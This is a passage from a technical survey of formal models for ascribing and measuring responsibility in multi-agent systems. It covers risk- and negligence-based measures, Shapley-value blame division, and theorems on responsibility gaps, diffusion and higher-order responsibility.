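Most of these measures are supported by examples. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) instead list requirements and ask which measures can meet them. They first give each decision a value between 0 and 1, then combine the values into the responsibility of an agent or a group, which is the opposite direction to Friedenberg and Halpern. Each value depends on how an action changed the probability of a bad outcome, not on whether it caused one.

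They compare three ways to value an action:

- **Likelihood:** how much the action raised the lowest probability of the bad outcome that was still achievable if everything else went well.
- **Risk:** how much the action worsened the best achievable result, in whichever possible situation it did the most harm.
- **Negligence:** the action's risk minus the risk of the least risky action available.

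Two self-driving vehicles approach each other on a two-lane road. They pass safely if both move to their own right or both to their own left, and otherwise they crash. Neither can detect the other's move in time to react. Each move has a risk value of 1, because the other vehicle might make the opposite move. Each has a negligence value of 0, because neither move is riskier than the other.

In another example, two agents can each run a costly test on a component, and a fault goes unnoticed if neither does. Skipping the test has a value of 1 for both risk and negligence, because testing is a safe alternative.

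The case of the two vehicles also shows that three plausible requirements conflict:

1. The same action, taken on the same information, always has the same value.
2. An action that certainly avoids the bad outcome, when every alternative would certainly have led to it, has value 0.
3. An action that certainly leads to the bad outcome, when every alternative would certainly have avoided it, has value 1.

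Suppose the tree lists vehicle A first and vehicle B second. If A has moved left, moving right makes a crash certain, so by requirement 3 moving right has value 1 for B. If A has moved right, moving right is the only way for B to avoid a crash, so by requirement 2 it has value 0. But B cannot tell these situations apart, so by requirement 1 moving right must have the same value in both, which means no measure can meet all three requirements.

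Hiller and colleagues think the first should be kept, because responsibility should not depend on facts the agent had no access to. The other two can still hold in a weaker form that applies only when the action is certain to succeed or fail in every situation the agent considers possible.

They add requirements for the combined result. The table lists the main ones, along with the three above.

| Requirement | Likelihood | Risk | Negligence |
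|---|---|---|---|
| **Same action and same information, same value** | no | yes | yes |
| **The only safe action has value 0** | yes | no | yes |
| **The only harmful action has value 1** | yes | yes | no |
| **Everyone has a strategy that is sure to avoid responsibility** | no | no | yes |
| **Without chance or ambiguity, someone is responsible for any avoidable bad outcome** | yes | yes | no |
| **An agent in complete control who reaches a good outcome has no responsibility** | yes | yes | yes |

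Hiller and colleagues list the likelihood measure as meeting the fourth requirement, but the two-vehicle case is a counterexample. Whichever way B moves, A may have moved the other way, and B's move then has value 1, so B has no strategy that is sure to avoid responsibility. The same argument applies to any measure that meets the third requirement.

This leaves a choice between the risk and negligence measures. Under the risk measure, some agent is always responsible for an avoidable crash, but a vehicle may be responsible for a crash it had no way to foresee. Under the negligence measure, an agent can always avoid blame, but nobody is responsible for some crashes. The choice resembles the one between ordinary and inexcusable passive responsibility. As with inexcusable responsibility, negligence seems the better basis for criticising an agent because only agents who had a better option count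 as negligent.

An agent may make many decisions, so the values have to be combined. Adding them up can produce a total above 1, and averaging lets an agent dilute a reckless decision with harmless ones. Taking the highest value ignores everything else the agent did. Hiller and colleagues prefer the formula

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the values of the decisions. Suppose the operator of a machine ignores a warning, with a 90% chance of irreversible damage, and then ignores it again. The combined responsibility is 0.9 after the first time and 0.99 after the second.

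This is provably the only formula with four properties: the result is linear in each value, it does not depend on who decided or when, a decision with value 0 leaves it unchanged, and a decision with value 1 makes it 1. In this model, a later repair does not reduce the operator's responsibility, even if the machine survives undamaged. The number therefore measures how recklessly the operator behaved, and it can be high even when no harm occurs.

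### Do people divide responsibility this way?

Friedenberg and Halpern intend their definition both to describe how people assign blame and to guide how they should. In 2019 they were still planning experiments to test the description, for example by checking whether people blame a group less when coordination seems harder. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspected that people consider an agent both as an individual and as a member of a group, which would explain why a purely individual measure seems wrong for the fishermen.

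Friedenberg and Halpern report that Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez (2016) applied the Shapley value to cases in which several parties cause damage one after another, and the amount each causes depends on what earlier parties did. The resulting shares fitted some earlier court decisions and legal writing well. This supports using the Shapley value to divide compensation, but judges who divide a payment are not necessarily measuring blame.

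Other legal rules do not fit a division into shares. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the parties, who must then try to collect the others' shares from them. Friedenberg and Halpern think this rule is more likely to serve a purpose such as protecting a victim when one party cannot pay than to imply that each party is wholly responsible. In their view, degrees of blame become relevant when the parties divide the payment among themselves. Courts also consider how far each party departed from accepted standards of conduct, which neither the Shapley value nor the degree of responsibility measures.

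## How do the models deal with chance and risk?

Definitions that require a guaranteed way to prevent harm assign no responsibility when no action is certain to prevent it. Gladyshev and colleagues illustrate this with a health-care agent that must choose a treatment for a patient. Untreated, the patient has a 60% probability of dying. Treatment A lowers this to 55%, B to 30% and C to 10%. If the agent chooses A and the patient dies, the agent is not counterfactually responsible, because no treatment was certain to prevent the death. The same would be true even if C had lowered the risk to one in a million. Passive responsibility depends on whether this particular patient would have survived with another treatment, which the probabilities alone do not determine.

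In the other example, the definition of counterfactual responsibility is too strict. A self-driving car on a highway has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed. Speeding up raises the risk to 0.005%, and stopping at a parking lot lowers it to zero. Because stopping would have guaranteed that no accident happened, even a car that keeps its speed is counterfactually responsible for any accident it has. A car that speeds up is responsible if it crashes but not if it arrives safely, although it took the same risk in both cases.

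### The safest option, or no added risk

Gladyshev and colleagues respond by holding agents responsible for the risk rather than the harm. They define two notions:

- **Failing to choose the safest option.** For some number r, the probability of harm after the group's action is at least r, the group had an action that it knew would bring the probability below r, and no smaller group within it had one.
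- **Increasing the risk.** The probability of harm is higher than it was before the action, the group had an action that it knew would keep the probability from rising, and no smaller group within it had one.

The table compares them with the usual counterfactual notion.

| Choice | Risk of harm | Counterfactually responsible if harm occurs | Failed to choose the safest option | Increased the risk |
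|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment A** | 55% | no | yes | no |
| **Treatment B** | 30% | no | yes | no |
| **Treatment C** | 10% | no | no | no |
| **Keep the same speed** | 0.001% | yes | yes | no |
| **Speed up** | 0.005% | yes | yes | yes |
| **Stop** | 0 | harm cannot occur | no | no |

Neither notion suits both examples. If agents must always choose the safest option, every ordinary driver is at fault, because parking is safer. But if they only have to avoid increasing the risk, an agent that picks treatment A has done nothing wrong, even though C was also available. The stricter notion seems right for agents whose job is to reduce a risk, and the more lenient one for agents doing something else, but one cannot tell from the probabilities which kind an agent is.

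The lenient notion also depends on what counts as the risk "before the action", which in the model is the risk one step earlier. A car that sped up a minute ago and now holds its speed is no longer increasing the risk, so it is responsible only for the moment when it accelerated.

In a 2023 paper, the same researchers used a fixed threshold instead. A group was responsible if the risk exceeded the threshold and the group could have kept it at or below that level. The car that speeds up is responsible at a threshold of 0.001% but not at 0.005%. The researchers now point out that the law seldom gives such a number. Endangerment offences, such as reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it, do not specify the probability at which conduct becomes criminal.

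Because r can vary, a group and its members can be responsible at the same time. Suppose either of two engineers can cut the risk of a fault from 50% to 30%, and both together can cut it to 10%. If neither does anything, each is individually responsible, since each could have brought the risk below 50%. The pair is also responsible, since only the two together could have brought it below 30%. Counting both the individuals and the pair as responsible seems to describe the case better than counting only one or the other.

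### When the harm never happens

Both definitions refer to the probability of harm, so an agent that chooses treatment B is responsible whether the patient lives or dies. The usual template requires the outcome to have occurred. It still applies if one takes the outcome to be "the risk was higher than it had to be", which is true even if the patient recovers.

Luck then does not affect the verdict, which is an advantage when judging how an agent behaved, but the verdict no longer covers the death itself. If the agent chooses C and the patient dies, nobody is responsible for anything. If it chooses B and the patient dies, it is responsible for a 30% risk when 10% was possible, but the definition does not connect that choice with the death, which might also have happened under C.

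To express these notions, a logic must compare the probability of the same event in different situations, which hardly any existing probability logic can do. Gladyshev and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only a fixed, finite list of probabilities, much as medicine leaflets use categories such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000". "For some number r" can then be written as a finite series of alternatives joined by "or". A program can check a formula in time proportional to the formula's length times the size of the model. But each formula covers a fixed number of steps, so the logic cannot express "at some point in the past, the group could have lowered the risk".

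### Measuring sets of histories

Long histories are also difficult, because the probability of almost any pattern tends towards 0 or 1 as the history grows. In *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Oren (2024) turn Parker and colleagues' notions of active, passive and contributive responsibility into degrees and compare three ways to calculate them. An agent's degree of active responsibility is the share of histories, among those where the outcome occurs, in which the agent keeps to its plan. Its degree of passive responsibility is the share of histories, among those where the outcome does not occur, in which the other agents keep to theirs. Contributive responsibility uses an average over the groups the agent could belong to.

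Calculating a share requires a measure of how large a set of histories is. Mu and Oren use:

- the number of histories in the set;
- their total probability;
- their *entropy*, which is the rate at which the number of histories grows with their length. If N(n) is the number of histories of length n, the entropy is the limit of log₂(1 + N(n))/n as n increases.

They test these on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. There are four combinations per round and so 4ⁿ histories of n rounds, which gives an entropy of 2. Consider two tasks for the players:

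| Task | Probability over n rounds if choices are random | Limit of the probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Make the same choice in every round** | (1/2)ⁿ | 0 | 1 |
| **Make different choices at least once in every 100 rounds** | (1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰)ⁿ | 0 | about 1.99 |

The first task is much harder, since random play will nearly always achieve the second. But both probabilities tend to 0, so in the limit they don't distinguish the tasks, whereas entropy does. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, divide the entropy by its maximum of 2, which gives 0.5 for the first task and almost 1 for the second.

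But this objection to probability applies only in the limit. Over 1,000 rounds, the probability of achieving the first task is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰, and that of failing at the second is less than 1 in 10²⁷. No real system runs long enough for these probabilities to look alike. Entropy also adds less than it may seem to. When all choices are equally likely, it equals 2 plus 1/n times the base-2 logarithm of the probability, so it measures how fast the probability shrinks per round. One could use that rate directly, and it would also account for some choices being more likely than others, which entropy does not.

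Mu and Oren's results for Player 1 are as follows, where t is the number of rounds. Each player defects with probability 1/4 in the first row, and both choices are equally likely in the other rows.

| Outcome | Kind of responsibility | By number | By probability | By entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 cooperates at least once** | active | 1/2 | 1/4 | approaches 1 |
| **Both cooperate in at least one round** | passive | 1/3 | 1/3 | rises from 1/2 towards 1 |
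| **Both make the same choice in every round** | contributive | 1/2ᵗ | 1/2ᵗ | 1/(2t) |

Mu and Oren prefer the entropy figures because these change gradually with the difficulty of the task. In the last row, for example, Player 1's degree after ten rounds is 1/20 by entropy and only 1/1,024 by the other measures.

The outcome in the first row, which Mu and Oren write as "reward or payoff₂", consists of the two results in which Player 2 cooperates. Player 1 has no influence over whether Player 2 cooperates and does not bear active responsibility under the yes-or-no definition, yet Player 1's degree is positive on all three measures. The figure of 1/4 is only the probability that Player 1 defects, as the plan for the last round requires. A degree of this kind should be calculated only for agents who pass the yes-or-no test.

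The entropy figures in the first two rows approach 1 because the measure is a ratio of logarithms. If a third of N histories count towards a player's responsibility, the measure is log(N/3)/log N, which approaches 1 as N grows. The same would happen with a share of one in a thousand. Entropy can therefore distinguish between shares that shrink exponentially, for which the other measures all approach 0, but not between shares that stay constant.

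### Planning with a degree of responsibility

An agent that can calculate its degree of responsibility can consider it when choosing what to do. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) provides a logic for this called PATL+R. It extends probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic, which has formulas such as "this coalition has a strategy under which a collision occurs within ten steps with probability at most 0.01". PATL+R adds formulas about expected reward and about degrees of active and passive responsibility, calculated from probabilities as above.

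Each agent then has a utility such as

λ₁ × expected reward − λ₂ × degree of responsibility,

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much reward an agent will give up to avoid responsibility. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium that also satisfies a given formula. Mu and colleagues prove that both checking a formula and computing such an equilibrium are possible in polynomial space. They assume that strategies are *memoryless*, meaning that an agent's choice depends only on the current state and not on how it arose.

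In an example from Mu and colleagues, someone repeatedly throws a ball to two agents, and each either tries to catch it or skips the throw. If both try, they collide, and if neither does, the ball drops. Agent 1 earns 2 for catching and 1 for skipping, while Agent 2 earns 1 for catching and 2 for skipping. The outcome to avoid is a collision or a drop within two throws. Mu and colleagues find an equilibrium for agents who care only about responsibility, in which Agent 1 always catches and Agent 2 always skips. The researchers also work out a case in which the agents care only about reward, but not one in which the agents weigh reward against responsibility.

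If an agent's degree of responsibility is a share of the histories with the outcome, it does not depend on how likely the outcome is, which is a serious drawback in planning. Suppose the outcome to avoid is that Agent 1 skips the next throw. Agent 1 skips in every history with this outcome, so its degree of active responsibility is 1, whether it skips every time or one time in a million. An agent that minimised this degree would gain nothing by making the outcome rarer, unless it could rule it out altogether. The formula also divides zero by zero at the equilibrium in the ball game, where neither a collision nor a drop ever occurs.

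### Two cars on an icy road

Mu and Najib avoid this drawback by basing responsibility on the probability of the outcome itself. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. They crash unless at least one stops. Car 1 has a 20% chance of sliding on if it brakes, and Car 2 has a 60% chance.

For any group of cars, one keeps the group's strategies fixed, lets all the others do whatever makes a crash least likely, and finds the probability of a crash. Suppose that neither car brakes. The results are:

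- with both cars' strategies fixed: 1;
- with only Car 1's fixed: 0.6, because Car 2 would brake and might slide;
- with only Car 2's fixed: 0.2;
- with neither fixed: 0.12, the chance that both brake and both slide.

A car's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value for these numbers. Car 1 raises the probability by 0.48 if it joins first and by 0.8 if it joins second, so its degree is the average, 0.64. Car 2's degree is 0.24, and the two add up to 0.88, the part of the risk the cars could have avoided. Car 1 has the larger degree because it had the better chance of stopping.

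The same calculation gives the degrees for the other combinations:

| Who brakes | Probability of a crash | Car 1's degree | Car 2's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| **Only Car 1** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| **Only Car 2** | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| **Both** | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

A car that always brakes is not responsible, even if it slides into the junction. The degree of responsibility depends on the strategies, not on what happened, as with Gladyshev and colleagues' notions. A car whose strategy is to brake half the time therefore has the same degree of responsibility whether or not it brakes on a given day.

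Mu and Najib then subtract the degree, multiplied by a weight, from each agent's expected payoff and look for a Nash equilibrium. In their worked example, the formulas make Car 1's degree 0 whatever the cars do. This contradicts the 0.64 above, so the example's numbers are not reliable. A simpler case shows how the method works. Suppose that not braking saves each car time worth 1, that the weight is 10, and that a crash does not otherwise lower the cars' payoffs. Car 1 loses at least 4.8 by not braking, more than the time is worth, so it brakes. Given that Car 1 brakes, Car 2 loses 0.8 by not braking. This is less than the time is worth, so Car 2 drives on. In the only equilibrium, the chance of a crash is 20%, although 12% was possible. Car 2 would brake as well only if the weight exceeded 12.5.

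The car with the worse grip therefore has less reason to be careful, and its owner has less reason to buy winter tyres. A bad choice could count against Car 2 if the model started earlier, as with the driver who left the radio off.

An agent's responsibility can fall when the outcome becomes broader, even if the broader outcome is avoidable, although Mu and Najib state that it cannot. Suppose a car can turn left, which is certain to make it late, or right, which is certain to get it there on time but has a 90% chance of a toll. If it turns left, its degree of responsibility for being late is 1. Its degree for "being late or paying a toll" is only 0.1, because turning right would have lowered the probability from 1 to 0.9. The lower figure is sensible because the car had little power over the broader outcome, so the stated property has to be dropped.

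### Blame for a team's lost performance

A team of robots may finish its work without an accident and still achieve much less than it could have. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) divides blame for this kind of loss among the agents. It uses the *multi-agent Markov decision process*, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the current state and the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state. The agents share a reward at every step, and later rewards count for less. The loss is the expected total reward of the best joint strategy minus that of the strategies the agents followed.

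Two ways to divide blame are *marginal contribution* and the Shapley value. Under marginal contribution, each agent's blame is the amount the team could have gained if that agent alone had changed its strategy. An example shows how the two methods differ. Two robots can carry a large crate together, worth 10 to the team, or each can carry a small box alone, worth 1. Robot 2 carries a box.

| Robot 1 | Team's score | Loss | Marginal contributions of Robots 1 and 2 | Shapley values of Robots 1 and 2 |
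|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waits at the crate** | 1 | 9 | 1 and 9 | 0.5 and 8.5 |
| **Carries a box** | 2 | 8 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

The marginal contributions add up to more than the loss in the top row, and they are zero in the bottom row because neither robot could have reduced the loss alone. The Shapley values always add up to the loss. But when Robot 1 carries a box instead of waiting, Robot 1's blame rises from 0.5 to 4 even though the team does better.

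Under what Triantafyllou and colleagues call *performance monotonicity*, an agent should not receive more blame for switching to a strategy that serves the team at least as well, given what the others do. The Shapley value fails this requirement, and the Banzhaf index can assign blame that adds up to more than the loss. They propose a new method that satisfies performance monotonicity but leaves part of the loss unassigned.

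The Shapley value's scores of 4 and 4 are a reasonable explanation of why the crate is still there, because both robots ignored it. The failure matters when the robots learn from the scores. These scores would then be harmful, because they would teach Robot 1 to stand and wait for a partner that isn't coming.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider a judge who has only an estimate of the agents' strategies. Their requirement of *Blackstone consistency* is that no agent receives more blame than it would if the strategies were known. The name comes from the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, the methods that assigned more blame in total were typically less robust to errors in the estimate, so a judge who wants to explain the full loss and also protect the innocent needs an accurate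 estimate.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Judging causation, unlike assigning blame for an expected loss, requires knowing what would have happened on a particular occasion, which the probabilities alone do not determine. Suppose the health-care agent chose treatment B and the patient died. Out of 100 such patients, 30 would die under B and 10 under C. If those 10 are all among the 30, C would have saved 20 of the 30 who died under B. If the 10 are all among the other 70, C would have saved all 30. Both cases fit the probabilities, so the chance that C would have saved this patient could be anywhere from two thirds to certainty.

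*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by the same three researchers, addresses this problem for a model where each agent sees only part of the state. It turns the process into a structural causal model in which every chance event has a hidden noise variable. Once the values of these variables are fixed, the process is deterministic. To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, one keeps the noise values that produced the actual history, changes one action and runs the model again. The other agents then respond to the change according to their strategies.

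Many causal models fit the same probabilities but give different answers, so researchers have to choose one. The experiments use Gumbel-Max models, which have a property called *counterfactual stability*. In the medical case, this rules out a patient who survived B but would have died under C, because C makes survival more likely. The chance that C would have saved the patient is then exactly two thirds, which is the lowest figure in the range and so the most favourable to an agent that chose B. No trial could confirm the assumption of counterfactual stability, because nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments. It would be false if, for example, a patient who survived B would have died under C from an allergy.

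The experiments tested two requirements for actual causes in Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid their cards for prizes. One, *counterfactual eligibility*, is meant to account for how each agent's action depends on what came before. The other excludes unnecessary parts of a cause and its witness taken together. In games with 12 actions, most histories had at least two actions that violated the first requirement under Halpern's modified definition, and at least three under the but-for test. Most also had four or more causes that violated the second requirement under Halpern's definition. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility after correcting for these violations ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how the degrees were calculated. The choice of definition can therefore change the result substantially.

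The same paper adjusts Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Under the adjusted measures, an agent cannot lower its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have had to be different to avoid the outcome. Under the original measure, if an agent ignores a warning three times, and each time would have been enough to cause a failure, each act has degree 1/3, whereas a single one would have had degree 1.

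Even if we know that another action would have changed the outcome, we may not know how. In a long history, an early action mostly affects the outcome indirectly. If a robot blocks a corridor, a delivery may be late because the corridor is blocked, or because other robots reacted by taking a bad detour. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits an action's total effect into the part that occurs through agents' later behaviour and the part that occurs through changes in the state. It then uses a set of axioms to divide the agents' part among them. This could show whether the first robot or the ones that took the detour made the larger difference, but only relative to the chosen causal model, because the total effect depends on what would have happened otherwise.

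## Why is it that sometimes nobody, or everybody, is responsible?

Under the counterfactual definition, matching pennies has a *responsibility gap*, and the example of the two polluting factories has *diffusion of responsibility*. Let φ be a bad outcome that was avoidable, and let R(h) be the set of agents responsible for φ in a history h where φ occurs. There is a gap in h if R(h) is empty, and diffusion if R(h) contains two or more agents. A procedure is *gap-free* if it never produces a gap and *diffusion-free* if it never produces diffusion.

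Diffusion leaves more agents to hold to account, but Jiang and Naumov consider it a problem because each agent can blame the others, and because bystanders often leave it to others to step in. A designer may therefore want exactly one responsible agent for every bad outcome. Most research on the question uses counterfactual responsibility, so unless qualified, "responsible" here means that the agent had a guaranteed way to prevent the outcome.

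### Three dancers

Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition. At the opening ceremony, a woman and a man from each team must wear the same colour. All three own red, white and blue costumes, but they forget to coordinate. Ann arrives in red, Bob in white and Charles in blue, and the organisers disqualify them.

If they chose their costumes at the same time, nobody is responsible, so the event is a gap. Whatever Ann wore, both men might have worn something else, and neither man could know what Ann would wear. Under the passive definition, however, the same event is a case of diffusion. All three are responsible, because each could have matched a partner if the others' choices had stayed the same.

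Now suppose they dress one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. Jiang and Naumov work through three of the six possible orders, and the other three follow by swapping the two men.

| When Ann dresses | Who is responsible for a disqualification |
|---|---|
| **First** | Bob and Charles |
| **Second** | Ann and the man who dresses last |
| **Last** | Ann |

If the order is Ann, Bob, Charles, Bob can match Ann, and if he does not, Charles still can. If the order is Bob, Charles, Ann, neither man can guarantee a match, because that depends on what Ann does, but Ann can always match one of them. The team can make sure that exactly one person is responsible only by letting Ann dress last.

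Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that traffic law also puts decisions in order, through "give way" signs and the "priority to the right" rule, so that a specific driver is responsible for a collision.

### When does putting agents in order not help?

Having agents act in turn cannot remove diffusion of responsibility that already exists when they all act at once. If each of two factories can save the fish whatever the other does, each can still do so when one acts before the other.

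Having agents act one after another does not always remove a responsibility gap either. In the clemency game, if the first to move refuses, whether that is the Board or the Governor, nobody is counterfactually responsible for Beach's imprisonment.

Adding responsibility for seeing to an outcome closes this gap, since whoever refuses sees to the imprisonment. Shi proves that the two notions together leave no gap in any game tree with two agents. Suppose an avoidable outcome occurs, and Alice is the agent who removed the last alternative to it. If Alice could have forced the outcome at every point of the history, she is responsible for seeing to it. If there was a point at which she could not force it, the other agent could have prevented it at that point, because in a two-agent tree one agent can always prevent what the other cannot force. The other agent is then counterfactually responsible.

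With three agents this argument fails, because preventing the outcome may take two of them together. Beach's actual case had a third agent. The Board had made clear that it would deny clemency, and the Governor had expressed support for it. In December 2014, a legislator introduced a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. In Shi's larger game, the state legislature moves first. If it approves the bill, the Governor decides alone, and if it rejects the bill, the old procedure applies. Beach can stay in prison in three ways:

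| Legislature | Board | Governor | Responsible for the imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approves the bill** | has no say | refuses | Governor, in both senses |
| **Rejects the bill** | recommends clemency | refuses | Governor, in both senses |
| **Rejects the bill** | denies clemency | has no turn | nobody, in either sense |

In the bottom row, the Legislature is not responsible because approving the bill would not have guaranteed a release. The Board could not have guaranteed one either, and it does not count as seeing to the imprisonment because at the start the Legislature could still have bypassed the Board. In reality, the Montana House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.

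### Who is responsible for the gap?

A gap is itself an outcome, so we can ask who could have prevented it. The Legislature could have prevented it by approving the bill, because the Governor would then have been responsible for any imprisonment. The Board could have prevented it by recommending clemency. Both are therefore counterfactually responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the imprisonment.

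Jiang and Naumov illustrate *second-order responsibility* with a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the committee's chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, the chair has second-order responsibility. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order gap.

Let G₀ be the set of histories in which the bad outcome occurs. The ordinary gap, G₁, is the set of histories in G₀ in which nobody had a guaranteed way to avoid G₀. The second-order gap, G₂, is the set of histories in G₁ in which nobody had a guaranteed way to avoid G₁. Higher-order gaps follow the same pattern.

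Suppose three factories, A, B and C, each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. The factories decide in alphabetical order whether to dump it.

| What happens | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Only C pollutes** | C | first |
| **A does not pollute, and B does** | B | second |
| **A pollutes** | A | third |

When only C pollutes, C could have saved the fish. B could not have guaranteed their survival, because C might have polluted anyway, but B could have ensured, by not polluting, that C would be responsible for any deaths. Similarly, A could have ensured, by not polluting, that B or C would have first- or second-order responsibility for any deaths.

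In this example the third-order gap is empty. Jiang and Naumov prove that the gap of order n is always empty when n agents each act once, and the factories show why. Membership in G₁ does not depend on C's action, and membership in G₂ depends only on A's. Membership in G₃ cannot depend on anyone's action, so G₃ contains either every history or none. It cannot contain every history, because the fish could have lived.

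Shi's corresponding theorem covers trees in which an agent may move several times. In these trees, each gap is strictly smaller than the one before, and no gap remains by order N − 1, where N is the number of endpoints. For the three factories, that would be order seven.

Both results assume that agents know all the earlier moves. In matching pennies, the gap consists of every mismatch. Neither player can be sure of avoiding a mismatch, so the gap stays the same at every order. Shi and Naumov confirm that gaps can persist in this way when information is imperfect.

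### Does this close the gap or only move it?

In the factory example, higher-order responsibility identifies a sensible culprit, but indirectly. Factory A dumped enough to kill the fish by itself, and Shi's notion of seeing to an outcome identifies it immediately. Calling A's responsibility "third-order" makes its connection to the fish's deaths sound remote. If a fourth factory joined the end of the queue, A's responsibility would become fourth-order, even though A had done nothing different.

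Higher-order responsibility is more useful in the clemency game with the Legislature, where neither of Shi's two notions identifies anyone as responsible. However, the Legislature could have ensured only that somebody would be responsible for Beach's imprisonment, not that Beach would go free. If the Governor had been firmly against clemency, a bill giving the Governor the sole decision would have closed the responsibility gap and left Beach in prison. A designer could likewise eliminate gaps by appointing a scapegoat.

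The gap over the imprisonment remains, but someone can now answer for the procedure, which is useful. Shi suggests that a first-order gap often shows that managers assigned tasks badly, and a second-order gap that the leadership never defined the managers' roles properly. However, the theorems apply only to agents in the tree, so whoever designed the procedure cannot be held responsible unless the modeller includes them. Including them can also excuse others. For example, when the Legislature is added, a Board that denies clemency is responsible only for the gap.

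Jiang and Naumov present higher-order responsibility as an alternative to holding groups responsible. If A holds back and B and C pollute, the smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C together, and each can blame the other. Only B, however, has second-order responsibility. Higher-order responsibility does not always single out one agent, since the Legislature and the Board share responsibility for the gap in Beach's case.

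### Must somebody be a dictator?

A procedure in which one agent decides everything has neither gaps nor diffusion. Several theorems show that avoiding both is difficult when agents share power.

Naumov and Tao study procedures that end in "yes" or "no". Agents may act at the same time within a step, but everyone knows what happened in earlier steps. An agent is a *dictator* at some point if the agent can guarantee either answer from there. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every history passes through a point where some agent is a dictator, though not necessarily the same agent each time. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure is gap-free if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

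In one example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee a result, but the dean could have guaranteed either result at the start, and so is responsible whatever the committee decides. In another example, two senators vote by secret ballot and the vice president breaks ties. After a tie, the vice president is a dictator and so is responsible, but when the senators agree, nobody is responsible.

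An elected dictatorship has no gaps, because the dictator in each history could have guaranteed the opposite result. To prove the converse, we follow a history of a gap-free procedure to the first point where anyone can guarantee a result. Suppose Alice can guarantee "no" there, but not "yes". Nobody else can guarantee "yes" either, because Alice could stop them. If Alice now follows a plan that guarantees "no", the others can act so that she never gains the power to guarantee "yes". The result is then "no", and nobody could have guaranteed "yes" at any point, which is a gap. So Alice must have been able to guarantee both results.

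The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- **Good results need a responsible agent too.** When either of two factories can save the fish by not polluting, both are responsible whenever the fish die, so there is no gap for the bad outcome. Neither factory is a dictator. The procedure fails Naumov and Tao's test only because nobody is counterfactually responsible when the fish live.
- **There are only two possible results.** Suppose Bob strikes out one of "yes", "no" and "maybe", and Alice picks one of the other two. Bob could have prevented any result, so there is never a gap, but neither of them can impose whichever result they like.
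- **Everyone knows the earlier moves.** Without this, there is still no gap if every history includes an agent who knows how to guarantee each result. But a gap-free procedure need only have, in every history, an agent who knows how to guarantee one result and has the power to guarantee the other, perhaps without knowing how.

Even that weaker condition does not rule out responsibility gaps. Suppose that when Bob draws straws for the council seat, he can also concede. He then knows how to lose, but he does not know which straw would make him win. If he draws the wrong one, nobody is responsible for his defeat.

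Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a similar theorem for diffusion in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. If agents act in turn and know all earlier moves, every diffusion-free procedure is an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The converse fails here, because a procedure can have a dictator and still allow diffusion. In the United States, Congress is a dictator in this sense because it can pass a bill over the President's veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since the President could have signed it. A secret majority vote among three or more people avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no voter can guarantee a result and so nobody is ever responsible.

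Procedures that give several agents a veto tend to have both problems. To launch American Minuteman II missiles, the President must authorise the launch and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped them. If the President authorises a launch and an officer does not turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch. This may be a good trade-off when the main danger is an unwanted launch, since any of the three people can prevent it.

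### Responsible for different things

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, also conclude that avoiding gaps requires giving something up, but they use a different notion of responsibility. An agent is responsible for a feature of an outcome if the agent's action contributed causally to it and, given the agent's beliefs about what others would do, another available action was less likely to contribute to it. A *void* is a feature for which nobody is responsible. For example, two friends forget to agree on a meeting place, go to different places and miss each other. If each thought the other was equally likely to go to either place, neither had a better choice, so neither is responsible for the failure to meet.

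*Fragmentation* means that different agents are responsible for different features. For example, a hiring committee is evenly split between three candidates, Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben.

| Who voted for whom | Responsible for hiring a social choice theorist | Responsible for hiring a man |
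|---|---|---|
| **A member who voted for Alice** | yes | no |
| **A member who voted for Charlie** | no | yes |
| **The chair, who voted for Ben** | yes | yes |

Fragmentation is not the same as diffusion. If every member were responsible for exactly the same features, there would be diffusion without fragmentation.

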